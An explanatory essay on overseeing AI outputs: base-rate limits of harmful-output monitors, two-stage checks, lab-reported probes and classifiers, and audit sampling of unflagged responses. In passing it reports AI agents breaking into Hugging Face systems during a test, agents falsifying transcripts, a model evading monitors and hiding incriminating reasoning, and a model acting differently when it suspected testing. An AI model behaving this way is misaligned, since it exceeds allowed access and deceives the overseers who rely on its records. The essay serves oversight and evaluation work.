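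The 2026 amendment also makes such measurement easier. An organisation needs to know applicants' ethnicity to compare decisions between ethnic groups, but data protection law restricts the use of that information. The amended Act allows more organisations to process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These include organisations that only use a high-risk system, which are allowed but not required to do so.

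### Reviewing cases or reviewing rates

Some evidence supports case review. Readers in Lee and colleagues' experiment were more willing to keep their own answer when they could see a contradiction, and participants in Reif and colleagues' experiments handled details well when they had the plain text. A person who reads a single decision can also stop it before it takes effect, which no one can do from a statistic. Some decisions should also depend on circumstances that the system never recorded. Green accepts that this kind of discretion matters in courts and welfare offices, and doesn't propose to abolish it.

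In case review, the reviewer usually sees one confident recommendation and has nothing to compare it with, which is the method's weakness. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, nearly everyone in this condition adopted the AI's answer. A possible remedy is to give the reviewer two independent outputs and highlight any disagreement between their conclusions. The evidence for using two outputs rather than three is weak, but two also take less time to read.

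The main reason to review rates is that such a gap exists only in the totals. Green's evidence that people fail at reviewing individual cases doesn't show that they would do better at reading sets, and the experiments with GROVE suggest that people's impressions of a set are rough even with 20 short texts. People seem better suited to deciding what to count and checking a sample of the labels, while a program does the counting. Most of Green's examples are predictive scores used in government, so the findings may not fully apply to reviewers of written answers, who can at least check the reasoning on the page.

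Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the decision in writing, with evidence that any planned human review works, and the public would have to be able to examine and approve the justification. The evidence would be the rate at which reviewers catch errors. If reviewers accept 97 percent of a system's recommendations, the system may be very good or the reviewers may be approving recommendations without checking them. An agency could find out by adding 100 recommendations with known errors to the reviewers' ordinary work. If they catch 30, the true detection rate is probably between 21 and 40 percent, and the agency knows that its reviewers miss most of the errors they are meant to catch.

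## Catching rare harmful outputs: checking every response or measuring the distribution

Once a model is in use, developers leave most of the reading to an automatic monitor. Suppose a model gives a billion responses a day, one in a million is harmful, and the monitor flags 95 percent of the harmful responses and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. If it blocks everything it flags, a day looks like this:

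| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | about 1 million |
| Delivered | 50 | about 999 million |

Only about one blocked response in a thousand is harmful. Better detection would hardly change this, because a monitor that caught all 1,000 harmful responses would still block a million harmless ones. With detection rate a, false-alarm rate b and harmful share R, the share of flags that are real is

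aR / (aR + b(1 − R))

When R is far smaller than b, this is roughly aR/b. For half the flags to be real, b would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousandth of its value in the example.

An operator also has to know a and b, but small tests leave both uncertain. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), which studies detectors for hidden marks in AI-written text, ran one detector on 5,000 unmarked texts. The false-alarm rate was 0.08 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval from 0.022 to 0.205 percent. In the example, that range would mean between 220,000 and 2 million false alarms a day. A detection rate of 95 percent, measured on 100 harmful outputs, has an exact 95 percent interval from 88.7 to 98.4 percent, so the monitor could be missing between 16 and 113 harmful responses a day.

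### The case for checking every response

The argument for a monitor rests on three premises:

1. Particular outputs do the harm.
2. A monitor checks all of them.
3. A monitor can stop a harmful output before it does damage.

Some harms can't be traced to a single output. A hiring model that slightly favours one group causes harm through thousands of decisions that are each defensible, and a model may flatter someone for months without ever giving a reply that a judge would block. But the rare, severe outputs that worry developers most, such as working instructions for a weapon, are each harmful by themselves.

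A monitor checks everything only where someone has switched it on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running. The incident supports wider coverage, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, at "significant compute cost". But developers can't extend monitoring to everyone, because people who download a model and run it on their own computers can leave the monitor out.

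The record a monitor reads may also be inaccurate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the same incident and, Henry reports, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. The obvious remedy is to keep the log somewhere the agent can't write to.

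The last premise is that the monitor can act in time. Some monitors score a reply while the model is still writing it and cut it off if they flag it, but by then the user has seen the beginning. In the example, the monitor also misses 50 harmful responses a day, which reach users in full. If one of them could cause a catastrophe, 95 percent detection isn't enough. Still, the monitor blocks 950 of 1,000, and to match that without a monitor, the developer would have to make the model produce harmful responses one-twentieth as often.

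An operator can also investigate accounts with many flags, since someone who repeatedly gets the model to produce harmful outputs will be flagged about 19 times for every harmful output the monitor misses. This works badly if false alarms repeatedly fall on the same people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced an Anthropic system for filtering prompts and replies about dangerous weapons, reports false alarms on 1.50 percent of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test but on 26.05 percent of those from a much harder, specialist test. A working chemist could therefore have more flags than most people with bad intentions. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer of these false alarms.

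### The case for measuring the distribution

The argument for measurement has three premises of its own:

1. At scale, the rate decides how much harm a model does.
2. A single output is very weak evidence about a rate.
3. A developer can learn the rate before release.

In the example, halving the model's harm rate prevents 500 harmful responses a day without blocking any harmless ones. A single overall rate counts a crude insult and a weapon recipe equally, which is a reason to measure separate rates for different levels of severity. Rates matter even when the concern is a single catastrophe, because its probability depends on how often the model produces responses that could cause it.

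A single harmful response proves that the rate of harmful outputs isn't zero, and reading it may reveal a cause that no average would show. A single harmless response provides almost no evidence about the rate. To judge how urgent the problem is, a developer also needs to know how many outputs were examined, because finding one harmful response among ten calls for a different reaction than finding one among ten million.

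The weakest premise is that a developer can know the rate before release. OpenAI warns that error rates on its most difficult test conversations don't represent average traffic. Its deployment simulations use ordinary traffic, but they can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which is five times the rate in the example. Rare-event estimators can estimate lower rates if their assumptions hold. Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten has an advantage over a monitor because the developer has it before any user sees a harmful response.

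Measurement alone doesn't block harmful responses, but someone has to judge a large set of outputs to establish that the monitor's catch rate is 950 out of 1,000 harmful responses.

### What a second, costlier check changes

The operator can send flagged responses to a slower and more expensive judge instead of blocking them immediately. Suppose this second judge has the same error rates as the first, 95 percent detection and 0.1 percent false alarms, and the system blocks a response only if both flag it. False alarms fall from a million a day to about 1,000, and nearly half of the blocked responses are harmful. But misses almost double, from 50 to about 98, because a harmful response gets through if either judge misses it.

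That calculation assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. A harmless response that fooled the first judge is probably a difficult case, such as a question about pesticide safety, and may well fool the second. The operator can also loosen the first check, since a flag there no longer blocks anything. These are the daily results:

| Arrangement | Harmful blocked | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Blocks that are real |
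|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 950 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Second check with unrelated mistakes | 902 | 98 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Second check wrong on 5% of harmless flags | 902 | 98 | 50,000 | 1.8% |
| Looser first check, second with unrelated mistakes | 945 | 55 | 50,000 | 1.9% |

The looser first check in the last row flags 99.5 percent of harmful responses and 5 percent of harmless ones. It recovers most of the lost detection, but the second judge must read 50 million responses a day instead of one million. If each reading costs ten times as much as a first check, the second stage adds 1 percent to the cost of checking with the strict first check and 50 percent with the loose one.

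A second check also reduces the flags to a number that people can review. At 30 seconds per flag, a reviewer would need about 8,300 hours to read a million flags, but 16 hours to read the 1,900 in the table's second row. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) suggests spending the money saved by a cheap first stage on a stronger second stage or on human reviewers.

Adding layers increases false alarms if each layer can block a response by itself. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots with seven layers of defence, estimates that blocking this way would refuse 7.8 percent of legitimate queries. The design instead lets flags accumulate before it refuses, which lowers the estimate to under 3 percent. Both figures come from modelling, not from measurements of a working service.

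### What laboratories report about their monitors

The cheapest monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic compares four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

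| System | Computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The costs are relative to the first system. The last system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without acting on its classifications. Its probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which averaged its own score with the probe's, so a high probe score could still outweigh a low second-stage score. In the example, a refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean 500,000 refusals a day, and nearly all of them would be mistakes if harmful requests are as rare as the example assumes.

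The evidence on failures is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious failure of the last system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. If the two systems were equally strong, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, with a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The cost saving is well established, but the gain in strength over the older systems could be due to chance. The attempts also came from people trying hard to defeat the system, so the figures aren't detection rates for ordinary use.

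Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a similar trade-off for cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes match or beat language-model judges at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The combined system uses the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and consults a language model for scores in between. Consulting it on 8 percent of cases gave fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. The researchers minimised an error score that gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The probes read only prompts, not replies, and they lose accuracy on kinds of input they weren't trained on, such as very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

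The technology site Nerdschalk reports that a monitor for biological and chemical threats, used with OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, blocked 98.7 percent of risky prompts in tests. OpenAI acknowledged that human oversight was still necessary. By the time of GPT-5.6, the company had added classifiers that use the model's activations to detect cyber abuse.

Monitors for misaligned behaviour often read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, recommended this method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may stop working. OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra seem to support that warning. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers told it to. In a simulation of more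 than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but part of that drop could come from weaker detection if Astra is harder to monitor.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team shares this concern, because more of a model's thinking may happen outside its written reasoning. The team is working on monitors that inspect activations directly. Some already run in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

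Developers can look for a monitor's misses by attacking it themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for weaknesses in the company's biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic wanted the system to match or exceed the combined findings of the outsiders the company pays to do the same work, and in October 2026 it declared that goal met. This kind of search finds failures that developers can fix, but it doesn't measure how many harmful responses the monitor misses in a normal day.

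### Reading what the monitor let through

To find out how many harmful responses the monitor misses, someone has to examine responses it didn't flag. If people read 3,000 of them at random and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, at most about one unflagged response in 1,000 is harmful. With 999 million unflagged responses a day, the monitor could still be missing about a million a day, although the true number is 50. The model produces only 1,000 harmful responses a day in total. To show that the monitor misses fewer than that, people would have to read 3 million unflagged responses without finding a harmful one, which would take 25,000 hours at 30 seconds each.

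Reviewers can find more misses by sampling the unflagged responses with the highest monitor scores. Most monitors score each response and flag it if the score is above some threshold, so the misses are likely to be concentrated just below that threshold. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged responses contain 30 of the day's 50 misses. Reviewers who read a random 3,000 of those 10,000 will find nine misses on average, and multiplying by 10/3 gives an estimate of 30 for the whole group. If they find exactly nine, the 95 percent interval for the group runs from about 14 to 57. If they instead read 3,000 responses sampled from all the unflagged ones, they would find 0.00015 misses on average.

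This doesn't cover the other 20 misses, which are among the almost one billion responses that the monitor rated safe. An auditor should therefore sample some of those responses too, but report the two results separately. If the auditor reads 2,500 of the top 10,000 responses and 500 of the rest, each harmful response found in the top group represents four, while each one found in the rest represents about 2 million. A single chance find in the rest would therefore dominate a combined total.

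*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used this kind of design to check a classifier that judged which written security rules for coding agents had a matching built-in control. The researchers sorted the rules into three groups by the classifier's verdict, had people label 60 from each, and weighted the labels by group size, with weights from 2.40 to 63.18. The classifier found a match for 16.6 percent of rules, but only 4.4 percent had one by the strict human standard. Only 35 percent of its positive verdicts were right, with an interval from 22 to 49 percent. The definition of a match affected the results more than sampling error did. An audit of harmful outputs could easily have the same problem, since auditors who disagree about what is harmful will report different miss rates from the same sample.

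A stronger automatic judge can check far more responses than people can. If it checks 3 million random unflagged responses and wrongly flags 0.1 percent, people have 3,000 responses to read, which takes about 25 hours. If none of them is harmful and the judge catches 95 percent of what the monitor misses, the upper limit is about 1,050 misses a day. The 95 percent figure is doubtful, because a response that got past the monitor may also get past the judge.

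### Five types of failure

Which kind of oversight works better depends on the failure:

| Failure | Checking each response | Measuring the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Common and obvious | blocks most cases | finds it quickly, before release |
| Rare and obvious | blocks most cases, with many false alarms | needs millions of outputs or a rare-event estimator |
| Spread thinly | finds nothing to block | finds it by comparing groups or versions |
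| Invisible to the judge | lets it through | reports a rate near zero |
| Absent under test | can catch it in use | misses it before release, can find it afterwards |

If one response in 20 is obviously harmful, a tester who reads 100 will almost certainly notice. About 98 percent of a monitor's flags would be correct, but it would let 2.5 million harmful responses through each day while blocking 47.5 million, so the developer should repair the model instead of relying on the monitor. When obvious harm is rare, monitoring is more useful than measuring the rate. Before release, the developer may not know whether the rate is one in a million or one in ten million, but a monitor removes most of the harm in either case.

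Thinly spread defects, such as the hiring gaps, need comparisons between sets, because every response can pass the monitor.

Neither checking every response nor measuring the distribution works if the judge can't recognise the failure. Suppose a coding model sometimes inserts a security flaw so subtle that the judge flags flawed and sound programs equally often. Then a equals b, and the measured rate is b whatever R is. A flag gives no information about whether a program has the flaw. The formula that corrects for the judge's mistakes also fails, because it divides by a − b, which is zero. The developer needs a different judge, such as a program that attacks the code, a specialist with more time, or a monitor that reads activations. Some flaws may be discovered only when they cause damage.

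Other failures don't appear during testing, though the judge might recognise them if they did. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will have a low measured failure rate before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that can help. One model describes activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description, which rewards descriptions that preserve information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such a finding is a reason to distrust a low measured rate, but it doesn't provide the correct one. After release, a monitor can read what the model does outside the test, and the developer can use the same traffic to measure the rate again.

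### Using rates and monitors together

An operator needs the harm rate to set the monitor's threshold. Suppose delivering one harmful response is as bad as wrongly blocking 10,000 harmless ones. In the example, the monitor stops 950 harmful responses a day, which is equivalent to preventing 9.5 million wrong blocks. It wrongly blocks one million harmless responses, so it does far more good than harm. Now suppose better training makes harmful responses ten times rarer. The same monitor stops 95 a day, equivalent to 950,000 wrong blocks, but still wrongly blocks a million. It now does slightly more harm than good, and the operator should raise the threshold or add a second check.

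Averages can hide this problem even when the total looks good, because among the responses above the threshold, those closest to it are the least likely to be harmful. With the same costs, the operator should block a response only if its chance of being harmful is more than about one in 10,000. Calculating that chance from a score again requires the overall rate of harmful responses.

Some operators may prefer a guaranteed limit on misses, which a method called conformal prediction can provide using labelled examples. With 99 harmful examples, the operator can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new harmful response from the same source then has at most a 5 percent chance of scoring below it. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested a method of this kind on automatic checks of identity photographs. The method raised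 false alarms by 1 to 3 percentage points compared with a tuned rule that led to a similar number of retakes, and the paper recommends it where a documented limit on misses is a binding requirement. In the example, one percentage point would be 10 million extra false alarms a day. The guarantee also no longer holds when new kinds of harmful response appear.

Testers can use flags that people have confirmed to decide where to sample. If 600 of the 950 blocked harmful responses came from one type of request, a tester can resample those prompts, estimate the risk of each, and check whether a fix has worked. Testers also need random audits of the unflagged responses, because following only the flags would keep leading them to failures that the monitor already catches. The audits have to continue after release, because a monitor's detection rate can fall when users start sending different prompts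 or when the developer changes the model.

Outsiders rarely see these numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how well laboratories oversee their AI agents. A useful disclosure about a monitor would give the share of traffic it covers, its false-alarm rate, an estimate of how many harmful outputs it misses, and the number of unflagged outputs examined to make that estimate.
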